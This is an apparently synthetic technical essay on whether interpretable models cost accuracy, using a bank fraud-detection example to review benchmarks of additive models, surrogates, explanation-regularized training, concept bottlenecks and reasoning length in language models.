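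The best reply to Rudin is that simple models aren't scattered evenly among all models, so a large Rashomon set may contain none. Semenova and colleagues include a diagram of this failure and say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. The tolerance also matters, because a readable model in the bank's Rashomon set might do a full point worse on the training data than the best model, which is the loss the argument was supposed to rule out.

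According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models, a readable type described below, are likely to lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. The same paper says they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. The result for small datasets fits the error decomposition, in which restricting a model helps most when data are scarce.

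The reply doesn't show that Rudin is wrong about how often accurate readable models exist. Semenova and colleagues found some support for her claim in 52 public datasets. As they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, the training error fell, then levelled off as the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. This happened on every dataset, and the turning point was often a good choice of model size. So extra complexity eventually stopped helping, though not necessarily while the model was still small enough to read.

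As an easy check, they also suggest that the bank train several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this as a rule of thumb.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and argues that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with "often no excuse" for black boxes. This policy is reasonable wherever the effort of trying an interpretable model is small compared with the harm a bad decision could do. But the interpretable model's accuracy still has to be measured against the black box's, and researchers have tried to do this in several benchmarks.

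### Costs on 90 datasets

The most direct test is a 2022 benchmark on 90 tabular datasets, each with two classes. For every dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of black box: a random forest, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes. They also trained three kinds of interpretable model: a decision tree with at most seven leaves, a set of at most seven if-then rules and a logistic regression with at most seven coefficients.

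Finally, they trained surrogate models of the same small size on the black box's predictions instead of the true labels, and tested how well a surrogate would perform in place of the black box. They compared the best model of each type in three ways. In a hypothetical example, the F1 scores are 0.88 for the black box, 0.84 for the interpretable model and 0.85 for the surrogate.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
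|---|---|---|
| Cost of comprehensibility | Black box minus interpretable model | 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04 |
| Cost of explainability | Black box minus surrogate | 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03 |
| Benefit of explaining | Surrogate minus interpretable model | 0.85 − 0.84 = 0.01 |

The black box performed better on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%), usually by a small margin. On a few datasets, one model was far ahead, sometimes the black box and sometimes the interpretable model. An average would obscure these large gaps. The bank would most likely lose little accuracy by switching to an interpretable model, but there is some risk of a large loss. It can find out how much it would lose by training both models.

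The researchers looked for properties of the data that predict how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box. The loss tended to be larger when a straight line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) separated the classes poorly, and smaller when the data contained more noise, perhaps because the black boxes learned some of the noise. The researchers advise trying a black box when the data are complex and noisy, but the part about noise contradicts their own result.

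Surrogates did slightly better than interpretable models trained directly on the data. A surrogate, which copies a black box, can beat a model trained on the real labels when some of those labels are wrong. Suppose that 100 similar payments are genuine but the bank has mislabeled five of them as fraud. A small tree trained on those labels may use one of its seven leaves to fit the mistakes. A good black box may score all 100 as genuine, so a tree that copies it can use that leaf for something else.

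A bank that uses a surrogate for its decisions no longer has to worry about whether it is faithful to the black box, because the surrogate now makes the decisions. The rate at which the two models agree still limits how much their accuracy can differ. If a surrogate agrees with model A on 97% of payments, and model A is 94% accurate, the surrogate's accuracy must be between 91% and 97%.

### How the design affects these costs

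The limit of seven elements comes from psychological research on short-term memory. A looser limit would make the measured loss of accuracy smaller. An analyst could probably cope with a logistic regression of 12 features, especially on paper, but the benchmark doesn't class that as interpretable. It classes trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements as black boxes, so on some datasets the winning "black box" may have been a long logistic regression. However, the black boxes didn't include gradient boosting, which is often the strongest method for tabular data, so the true loss of accuracy could also be larger.

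The researchers also picked the best model of each type by its score on the test data. The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, and more so when there are more candidates. Each dataset had three interpretable candidates, up to six black boxes and five surrogates (the three small models plus two algorithms designed to produce surrogates).

A dataset of 900 cases leaves 225 for testing, so the measured accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate would have a standard error of two percentage points. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would overstate accuracy by 1.7 points for the interpretable models, 2.3 for the surrogates and 2.5 for six black boxes. That would produce an apparent cost of comprehensibility of 0.8 points and an apparent benefit of explaining of 0.6 points. The real distortion is smaller, because models tested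 on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes. But most of the measured costs were small too, so some of the black boxes' narrow wins may be due to luck. The researchers should have picked the models on separate validation data.

Another result is doubtful for a similar reason. The researchers found that surrogates clearly helped on datasets where the black box had been more accurate than the interpretable model, and made no significant difference on the rest. But a dataset is more likely to fall in the first group if the interpretable model scored low on the test data by chance. A surrogate with ordinary luck will then look better by comparison.

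### Additive models

The benchmark's interpretable models didn't include additive models with curved effects, which can be much larger and still readable. A generalized additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds them up:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant and each fⱼ is the curve for feature j. An S-shaped function then converts the log-odds into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

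For the payment that scored 0.87, the sum might look like this:

| Part of the model | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 |
| New phone | +2.4 |
| Amount of €800 | +1.7 |
| Foreign merchant | +1.1 |
| Long history with the bank | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.9, a probability of 0.87 |

The figures resemble SHAP values, but they are the model's own calculation, so they are exact and available immediately. The curve for the amount is also the same for every payment. An analyst can see from its graph, for example, that risk climbs steeply above €500 and then levels off.

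An additive model can't capture cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. A purchase at 3 a.m. may be suspicious for most customers but normal for a nurse who works nights, and a single curve for the hour has to average over both groups. Many modern additive models therefore include some terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. With 40 features there are 780 possible pairs, so the algorithm has to choose a few. There are 9,880 possible triples, and a picture of one is hard to read.

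Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their wide search for good settings, with cross-validation, took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

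This supports Rudin, and the tuning makes it less likely that a badly configured model decided the result. But it refutes only a strict trade-off, in which more readable models always predict worse, and a few good additive models are enough to do that. The bank could still lose a little accuracy, or a lot on an unusual dataset. The number of runs is also a poor guide to how far the result generalizes, because the relevant sample is the 20 datasets. In a Nemenyi test of all 14 methods, two methods would have had to differ by about 4.4 in average rank to count as significantly different.

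This study and the 90-dataset benchmark probably differ in tone largely because they define "interpretable" differently. A model with forty curves is far less restricted than a tree with seven leaves, so its approximation error should be lower. Tests with people would be needed to show whether analysts find forty curves easier to use than a black box.

### Choosing among interpretable models

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues, which covered 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, shows how much the choice of method affects accuracy. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked in a clear order. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, came first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), additive neural networks, and linear models with squared and multiplied features. Ordinary trees and plain linear models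 did worse. Someone who compared only a tree or a linear regression with a black box would therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

The models showed no such order on the 79 classification datasets. Explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes was behind, but the other models' results overlapped, and the properties of a dataset didn't predict which model would perform best. The bank's fraud problem is a classification task, so the bank would have to train several models to find the best one.

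Symbolic regression did well on small datasets but compared less well with other methods as datasets grew. Billa and colleagues gave it more time on some of the larger datasets, but this didn't help. Its formulas stayed very short however much data there was, and they suspect that its strong preference for simplicity kept it from learning finer patterns. The error decomposition also predicts this, because the approximation error of a small set of models matters more as data accumulate.

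Billa and colleagues' results on trees bear on Rudin's objection to judging readable models by CART. They compared ordinary CART-style trees with trees from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. On these datasets, GOSDT's trees had far fewer branches, which made them easier to read, but their predictions were only about as good as the ordinary trees' or slightly worse. This isn't conclusive, because the final training runs had a 300-second limit and GOSDT is one of the methods that could have used more time.

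GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax" and report that the more flexible additive models took 10 to 100 times as long as simple baselines. If an ordinary tree takes a tenth of a second, GOSDT would take ten seconds, which the bank would hardly notice in a monthly retraining, and it would save the time that Kernel SHAP needs for every held payment. The slowdown matters more on large datasets, where a search that takes 100 times as long may not finish. The additive neural networks were the slowest in the classification tests, but Billa and colleagues ran everything on one processor core, and a graphics card would have sped up these networks a lot.

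Unequal tuning can also change the ranking among readable models. The developers of the additive neural network had reported that it could beat explainable boosting machines. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the difference to the fact that the earlier study didn't let the boosting machines use pairs of features.

The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it can show only which interpretable model to try first. Billa and colleagues removed the synthetic datasets, but the rest come from the same public collection as those in the 90-dataset benchmark, so the two studies aren't independent samples of tabular datasets.

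*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving to an additive model, and only then trying something more complex, so that the developer can see how much each step improves performance. The bank could then measure how much its network adds. Rudin has proposed requiring organizations that introduce black-box models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

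### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes that interpretable models have to match are improving. One example is the tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a table of labeled cases and some new cases, it predicts the new cases' labels without further training. It can be very accurate, but nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction.

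Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made the last step of such a model readable. Their method, KernelICL, works as follows:

1. The network turns every labeled case and the new case into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers.
2. A simple formula gives each labeled case a weight according to how close its embedding is to the new one. One version uses exp(−γd²), where d is the distance and γ sets how fast the weight falls.
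3. The prediction is the weighted average of the labels.

Suppose γ is 1 and only three past payments are close to a new one, with squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. The weights, once divided by their total, are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. If the first and third payments were fraudulent, the new one scores 0.63. The analyst can look up the three cases and see how much each one counted.

Miftachov and colleagues tested KernelICL on 55 classification datasets. To isolate the effect of its readable last step, they also built a version with the same kind of network and training but an ordinary opaque last step.

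| Last step | Mean accuracy | Share of training cases that effectively count |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 82.91% | Not applicable |
| Distance-based weights, tuned | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbors, number tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbors | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The last column uses perplexity, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as spread out as a given set of unequal weights. The three weights above have a perplexity of about 2.5.

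The tuned version loses only 0.04 points, which Miftachov and colleagues call negligible. But if the bank had 10,000 labeled payments, 28.6% of them would be nearly 2,900, more than any analyst could read to understand one decision. An analyst could reasonably read five, but the version that uses five loses 1.6 points. So there is a trade-off when the explanation has to be short enough to use.

Even so, the version with five neighbors scored higher than a random forest (80.70%) and about the same as CatBoost (81.47%), a popular form of gradient boosting. Those two ran with default settings, and tuning might have put them ahead. Tuning KernelICL's weights took 43 seconds per dataset, compared with 1.3 for the opaque version. Leaving γ at its default reduced this to two seconds and lowered the score by only 0.06 points, but spread the weights over more cases.

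KernelICL is better described as a black box with a readable last step than as an interpretable model, because its embedding remains opaque. The analyst can see that the model treated five old payments as similar to the new one, but not why. Miftachov and colleagues examined this on a diabetes dataset and found that the five neighbors were especially close in blood glucose and body-mass index, the main risk factors. This is reassuring, but it is a post-hoc check on one dataset.

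Foundation models can also help build models that are fully interpretable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which feature combinations to include in an additive model. The black box is then used only during development, and the bank would make its decisions with the additive model.

### Images and text

These results are all for tables, and they depend on columns that mean something by themselves. A new phone is a reason for suspicion that an analyst can understand and a decision tree can use. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and whether any one of them is evidence of a dog depends on thousands of others. If the photographer moves the camera slightly to the left, almost every number changes, even though the picture still shows the same dog.

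A seven-leaf tree that splits on individual pixels, or an additive model with a curve for each pixel, would therefore have a very large approximation error. Neither would be useful to read, either. As Rudin points out, using only a few pixels doesn't make an image model interpretable, so the usual ways of simplifying models of tabular data don't apply.

Text falls somewhere in between, because single words have meanings. On Naylor and colleagues' hospital notes, logistic regression, which adds up one contribution per word, performed fairly close to a large network, perhaps because words such as the names of serious illnesses carry much of the information. Adding up words works less well when their order matters. "The payment was genuine, not fraudulent" and "the payment was fraudulent, not genuine" contain the same words, so the model would give them the same score.

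For images, Rudin defines interpretability differently. Birdwatchers explain an identification by pointing to the head or the throat and saying what it resembles. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that classifies birds similarly, by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But people can't interpret how the network measures similarity, just as they can't interpret KernelICL's embeddings. The network uses these comparisons to make its predictions, so the developers had to build them in during training.

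## Training a model to be explainable

The bird classifier is explainable because its developers designed it around comparisons. They could instead have kept an ordinary network and changed only the training objective, by adding an explanation loss with weight λ to the prediction loss. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, so the software has to recompute the model's explanation at every step and work out how each parameter affects it. LIME is far too slow for this. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed it at 1.54 seconds per small image on a laptop, compared with 45 millionths of a second for a gradient. At those speeds, explaining 50,000 training images once would take about 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with gradients.

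### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Suppose the bank's investigators rounded the time of each confirmed fraud to the whole minute. In the old payments, a seconds value of 00 would usually mean fraud. The network would learn this pattern and appear very accurate on old payments, but the pattern wouldn't help it catch new frauds, which can happen at any second.

Ross and colleagues' loss lets the engineers mark such a feature as irrelevant:

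Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is an ordinary prediction loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's predicted probability for that class. In the middle part, Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone marked feature j as irrelevant to case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly. The last part keeps the parameters θ small, which is standard practice.

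With two classes, the derivative is (1 − 2p)w, where p is the score and w is the rate at which the log-odds change with the feature. If a payment scores 0.87 and w is 1.5, the penalty is λ₁(−0.74 × 1.5)², or about 1.23λ₁. At a score of 0.5, the penalty is zero whatever w is, so it acts mainly on confident predictions.

The loss shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features but isn't designed to enlarge those of relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the boundary between classes, where a slight change in the feature doesn't affect the predicted class.

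They tested the penalty on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their small network got 96% of the ordinary test images right. They then made a version called Decoy MNIST by placing a 4-by-4-pixel gray square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, from 255 for a zero down to 30 for a nine. In the test images, the shade was random, and the network's accuracy fell to 55%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant during training, accuracy returned to its level on ordinary images.

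The penalty recovered about 40 points of accuracy, but only because the cue stopped working in the test images. On the training images, where the cue worked, the misled network scored 99.6%, compared with 98% for the network trained on ordinary images. If the test images had kept the giveaway shades, the misled network would probably have scored higher, and the penalty would have appeared to reduce accuracy. The bank could easily make this mistake, because the old payments it set aside for testing would have the same rounded times as the training payments.

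Choosing λ₁ is difficult for the same reason. Engineers normally pick the setting that scores best on validation data, but if those data contain the misleading cue, that setting may be zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but with λ₁ far too high the network did no better than guessing.

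Someone also has to mark which parts of the input the model should ignore. In another experiment, the researchers made tiny images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. Marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough if every training step included some of them.

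If a feature is useless in every case, like the seconds in the bank's data, engineers can delete the column. The penalty is more useful when the misleading part appears in different places, as the gray square does, or when people may have marked some features wrongly. The model can still use a marked feature that turns out to be informative, though it is penalized for doing so.

### Changing the explanation without changing the reasons

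Gradients describe how the network responds to small changes in its input, so shrinking one changes the network's behavior. Other kinds of explanation are less closely tied to what the model computes. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the concern that training a model to give explanations people like may make the explanations look better without improving how the model decides.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found something close to this in classifiers of film reviews. One version applied an explanation loss to attention weights, the numbers in a language network that control how much it uses each word. The attention weights' score rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 means that an explanation ranks all the marked words above the rest. Scores for gradient-based attributions of the same classifiers barely changed (50.7 to 50.6), as did those for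 another method (57.5 to 57.8). Someone who checked only the attention weights would have concluded that the classifier now relied on the right words, but the other methods give little support for that.

Developers should therefore judge an explanation loss by explanations it didn't train. The PEAR regularizer is a more encouraging case.

### Training explainers to agree

PEAR addresses the problem that different post-hoc methods often rank a model's features differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the network so that two explainers agree about it:

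(1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson].

Both correlations compare the two explainers' attributions for the same case. Pearson uses the attributions themselves and Spearman uses their ranks. (The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which would reward disagreement because training minimizes the loss.) The explainers are the gradient at the input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path leading to the input. The two explainers agree perfectly when the gradient is constant along the path, so the loss pushes the network toward behaving like a linear model.

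Agreement between other explainers improved too. On housing data, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that LIME and a smoothed version of gradients ordered the same way rose from 56% to 79%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With seven features there are 21 pairs, so agreement rose from about 12 pairs to about 17.

The researchers then raised λ step by step and plotted accuracy against the agreement between LIME and SHAP. Agreement rose along the curve and accuracy fell. These are the test accuracies, in percent, with μ at 0.75:

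| λ | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 79.1 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| 0.25 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| 0.75 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 79.0 |
| Linear model | 74.4 | 81.5 | 73.3 |

The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the first three figures for Bank Marketing are indistinguishable. The losses on the other two datasets are real. This study is one of the few that varied the amount of explainability and measured the effect on accuracy.

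Schwarzschild and colleagues call a loss acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, because a linear model needs no explainer. Measured against that lead, the loss varies a lot between datasets. At λ = 0.5, the network loses 1.2 points of an eight-point lead on Electricity, but 1.7 points of a 3.3-point lead on California Housing. The result also depends on μ. With only the Pearson term and the same λ, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below the linear model's.

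Training also takes longer. The researchers ran 50 passes through the data when λ was 0.5 or more, two-thirds more than the 30 they ran for lower values. Computing two explanations at each step adds further work.

Two explainers can agree and still both misrepresent the model. To check for this, the researchers added random columns to the data and counted how often an explainer ranked one among the five most important features. They conclude that the loss doesn't corrupt the explanations, and most of the figures support this. The rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity, for example, but it rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. The researchers didn't test whether people make better judgments when explainers agree.

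### Explanations that come with the prediction

Some networks produce the explanation while making the prediction, so nobody has to run an explainer afterwards. MILLET, the method in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, does this for time series such as heart traces or a household's electricity use.

An ordinary network of this type turns each time point into a list of 128 numbers, averages the lists over time and classifies the average. MILLET's best version classifies every time point separately and then averages:

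score = (1/t) × Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ,

where t is the number of time points, sⱼ is the score that point j gives to a class, and aⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. If three points have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 and scores of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.4, they contribute 1.8, −0.2 and 0.2, and the class gets 0.6. The contributions are the explanation, and they are exact. They show where in the series the evidence lies but not what the network saw there, because an opaque network still computes the 128 numbers.

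On one medium-sized dataset, training took up to 6% longer, depending on the version. In the running times given earlier, these networks produced explanations hundreds of times faster than SHAP, but SHAP is slow on long series. CAM, a post-hoc method that reads its heat map from the network's existing weights in a single pass, is a fairer comparison. On artificial web-traffic data, where the researchers knew which time points mattered, MILLET was only slightly better than CAM at locating them, scoring 0.612 against 0.607, while SHAP scored 0.266.

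MILLET's best version was no less accurate than the ordinary networks, averaging 84.6% against their 84.1% over three kinds of network and 85 datasets. Accuracy depended on the design, though, because a version that used only the weights aⱼ averaged 82.7%.

It's doubtful that the explanations caused the improvement. MILLET also changed how the networks handle the ends of a series and added dropout, a standard protection against overfitting. The ordinary networks had neither change. When the researchers added the changes one at a time on the three datasets where MILLET had helped most, balanced accuracy rose by 6.2 points in total. The new way of averaging contributed 0.9 points. The largest contribution, 2.2 points, came from the new handling of the ends, which the ordinary networks could also have used.

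Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, built a network that predicts the next step in a process, such as a loan application, and also names the inputs that were sufficient for the prediction. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The network makes its prediction and gives every input a number between 0 and 1.
2. The inputs that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The software replaces all the others with random values.
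3. The network predicts again from the altered case. One explanation loss penalizes it if the prediction changes, and another, with weight ξ, penalizes long explanations.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary network on four datasets. They chose the settings twice, once from a wide range of ξ and once from only small values, which allow longer explanations.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Self-explaining, wide range | Self-explaining, small ξ |
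|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk tickets | 66.9% | 79.9% | 73.0% |
| IT incidents | 69.2% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Loan applications | 77.9% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Loan offers | 75.5% | 71.8% | 71.4% |

With the wide range, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell on two. With small ξ, it rose on one and fell on three. Bassan and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't drop substantially on average, but the average depends on the 13-point gain on helpdesk tickets, which may have little to do with explanations. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment in training, and they tried five rates for the self-explaining network but describe only one, taken from an earlier paper, for the ordinary network. The seven-point gap between the two self-explaining versions also suggests that the settings matter about as much as whether the model explains itself. The paper doesn't report how much results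 varied between runs.

The gain in speed is clearer. Anchors, a post-hoc method that looks for the same kind of explanation, took an average of 18 to 291 seconds per case, depending on the dataset, and often hit the ten-minute limit. The self-explaining network took a few milliseconds at most. When the researchers checked whether the named inputs were sufficient, 61% to 81% of the network's explanations passed with small ξ, compared with 2% to 16% for Anchors. At least 19% of the network's explanations failed on every dataset, even though training had rewarded it for passing a similar test.

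A developer can also train the network and a separate explainer together. In *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021) add a loss whenever the two disagree. Their explainer predicts from a case's similarity to a few training examples, which a person could look up. On four small datasets, the network was about as accurate as one trained alone, and the explainer agreed with it more often than an explainer fitted afterwards did. Joint training took 18% to 69% longer than fitting the same sort of explainer to a finished network. That comparison leaves out the time spent training the finished network, so the real overhead is smaller.

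### Concept bottlenecks

The explanations so far refer to a model's inputs. A concept bottleneck model instead explains a prediction through concepts that people have named. One network takes a photograph and predicts concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail". A simpler model, often linear, then predicts "cat" from the concepts alone. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. People can supply the concept labels at some expense, or another AI model can supply them more cheaply.

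These models tend to be less accurate than black boxes because they lose anything in the photograph that no concept describes. This is an approximation error, so more data won't remove it, but better concepts might. Many developers instead add a side channel, a list of unnamed numbers that bypasses the concepts and goes straight to the final step. This usually makes the model as accurate as a black box, but the final step may then use the side channel instead of the concepts.

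In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how often a model's predictions depend on its side channel. They replace the side channel's content with a value that doesn't depend on the input. The share of predictions that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. A model that scores 100% doesn't need its side channel for any of its predictions.

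Like accuracy, the score can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. Suppose the bank's model held 120 of 1,000 payments with the side channel and none without it. Its score would be 88%, although every decision to hold a payment depended on the side channel. With 1,000 test cases, the inequality that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of about 4.3 points either way at 95% confidence. Their worked example gives two points, which is too narrow.

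Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in the addition task, where the concepts (which digit is in each image) contain everything needed for the answer. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for using the concepts, so there is no reason to expect it to use them.

Their remedy is an explanation loss that grows with the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. Strengthening this loss makes the model rely less on the side channel but lowers its accuracy, sometimes only slightly. On the photographs, the best model with a linear final step was 84.94% accurate without the loss and 84.75% with it. Adding the loss also shifted many of the largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair.

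In the addition task, models with a linear final step faced a much harsher choice. They could be accurate or rely on the concepts, but not both. The reason is that some rules don't fit a linear model even when it has all the right concepts. Suppose a payment is suspicious if exactly one of two things is true: it happened at night, or the customer usually shops at night. A linear score b + w₁ + w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

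- b < 0 (neither is true)
- b + w₁ > 0 (only the first)
- b + w₂ > 0 (only the second)
- b + w₁ + w₂ < 0 (both)

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding the other two gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. A side channel solves this by passing on the unnamed combination "at night, and not a night shopper". Models with a neural network as their final step could stay accurate using the concepts alone, but a person can't follow that step. Debot and Marra largely avoided this trade-off by giving one design a set of logical rules taken from decision trees, which brought both accuracy and independence close to 100% on this task.

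Requiring both readable concepts and a readable final step may therefore reduce accuracy a lot, while requiring only one reduces it less. The size of the loss depends on whether somebody can find rules that suit the problem, and finding them again takes time.

### When explanations seem to raise accuracy

Some researchers report that training with explanations makes a model more accurate. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues tested this in *IMPACTX* (2025) with three networks on three image collections. They first trained a network as usual and computed a SHAP map for the correct label of every training image. Then they froze most of the network and trained a second one beside it to reproduce the SHAP maps. A final classifier used what both networks extracted from the image.

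Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 0.24 to 4.72 percentage points. The largest gain was from 91.07% to 95.79%. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, although some gains are small (0.24 points is 19 of 8,000 test images) and the results include no measure of variance between runs.

The method takes a lot of computation to train. Each SHAP map requires 2,000 model evaluations, so 50,000 training images require 100 million evaluations, equivalent to 2,000 complete passes through the images. After training, the second network produces a map for each new image without running SHAP.

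But the improved model differs from the original both in learning from SHAP maps and in having a second network of nearly the same design. Two networks often do better than one even when no explanations are involved. Apicella and colleagues could have separated these causes by training the same pair of networks with λ at zero, so that the maps had no influence, but they only tried values from 0.2 to 1.4. They could also have given the second network the wrong maps.

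Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a control of the latter kind. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the bus?" If most buses in the training photographs are red, a model can do well by answering "red" without using the photograph. Researchers built the VQA-CPv2 dataset to expose this by making different answers common in the training and test questions.

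Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by eight to ten points. Both add an explanation loss that makes the model's answers more sensitive to the parts of the photograph that people consider relevant. To test whether the gains came from relying on the relevant regions, Shrestha and colleagues retrained the models with incorrect importance scores. In one version, they reversed people's scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most. In others, they drew the scores at random.

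| Regions the model learned to use | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

These figures are averages over five runs. The versions with an explanation loss didn't differ significantly from one another and tended to get the same questions right. For HINT, the random regions account for 8.0 points of the gain, which leaves 0.1 for the content of the explanations.

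Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss helped by disturbing the training, so that the models partly forgot which answers had been common. This would help because different answers were common in the test. Accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test this idea, they replaced the explanation loss with one that pushes the score of every possible answer toward zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on the test without any information about regions.

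On a related dataset, VQAv2, the same answers are common in training and testing, so forgetting them lowers accuracy, which fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method when using people's own regions. The same explanation loss therefore appears to raise accuracy by eight or nine points or lower it by three, depending on the test.

People's cues about which regions were relevant improved the models' explanations a little but didn't make the answers more accurate. In about 30% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three that people rated highest. For SCR, the figure was about 20%. Both figures were lower with irrelevant or random regions.

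Explanation losses could still raise accuracy for the intended reason. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with two rules, marking different pixels made the network learn different rules, so the content of the marks mattered. They didn't try random marks on Decoy MNIST, but the square covers only 16 of 784 pixels and its corner varies between images, so random marks of the same size would seldom hit it. But the result on visual questions means that a rise in accuracy alone isn't evidence that a model has learned better reasons. IMPACTX's gains, for example, could have occurred whether or not the SHAP maps contributed anything.

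The random-target control also helps explain losses of accuracy. If random targets lower accuracy as much as real ones, the loss comes from constraining the training, and choosing better explanations won't reduce it. On VQAv2, HINT lost 3.1 points with relevant regions as targets and 4.9 with fixed random ones, while SCR lost about the same with both.

If the bank's analysts spend a week marking which features were irrelevant to each old payment, the engineers should train one version of the model with those marks, one with the marks shuffled and one with no marks, using the same seeds and splits. They should test all three on payments from a later period, when a misleading cue in the old data may no longer predict the right answer. If the model trained with shuffled marks is as accurate as the one trained with the real marks, the analysts' work hasn't improved accuracy, though it may still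 have changed the explanations.

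## The cost of explanation in large language models

When the bank asks a large language model for a verdict and written reasoning, the reasoning can change the verdict if it comes first. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and the model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Each extra token lets the model do more computation and store intermediate results. For example, the model might write down what the customer spent in each of the last six months and then compare the new payment with those totals. If the engineers limit the reasoning to one sentence so that analysts can read it quickly, the model no longer writes down the totals, and its verdict may change. With SHAP, by contrast, the bank can shorten an explanation without affecting the score.

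*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one reasoning model, found that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which performance declines. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites a finding that explicit reasoning helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, so its value for judging payments is uncertain.

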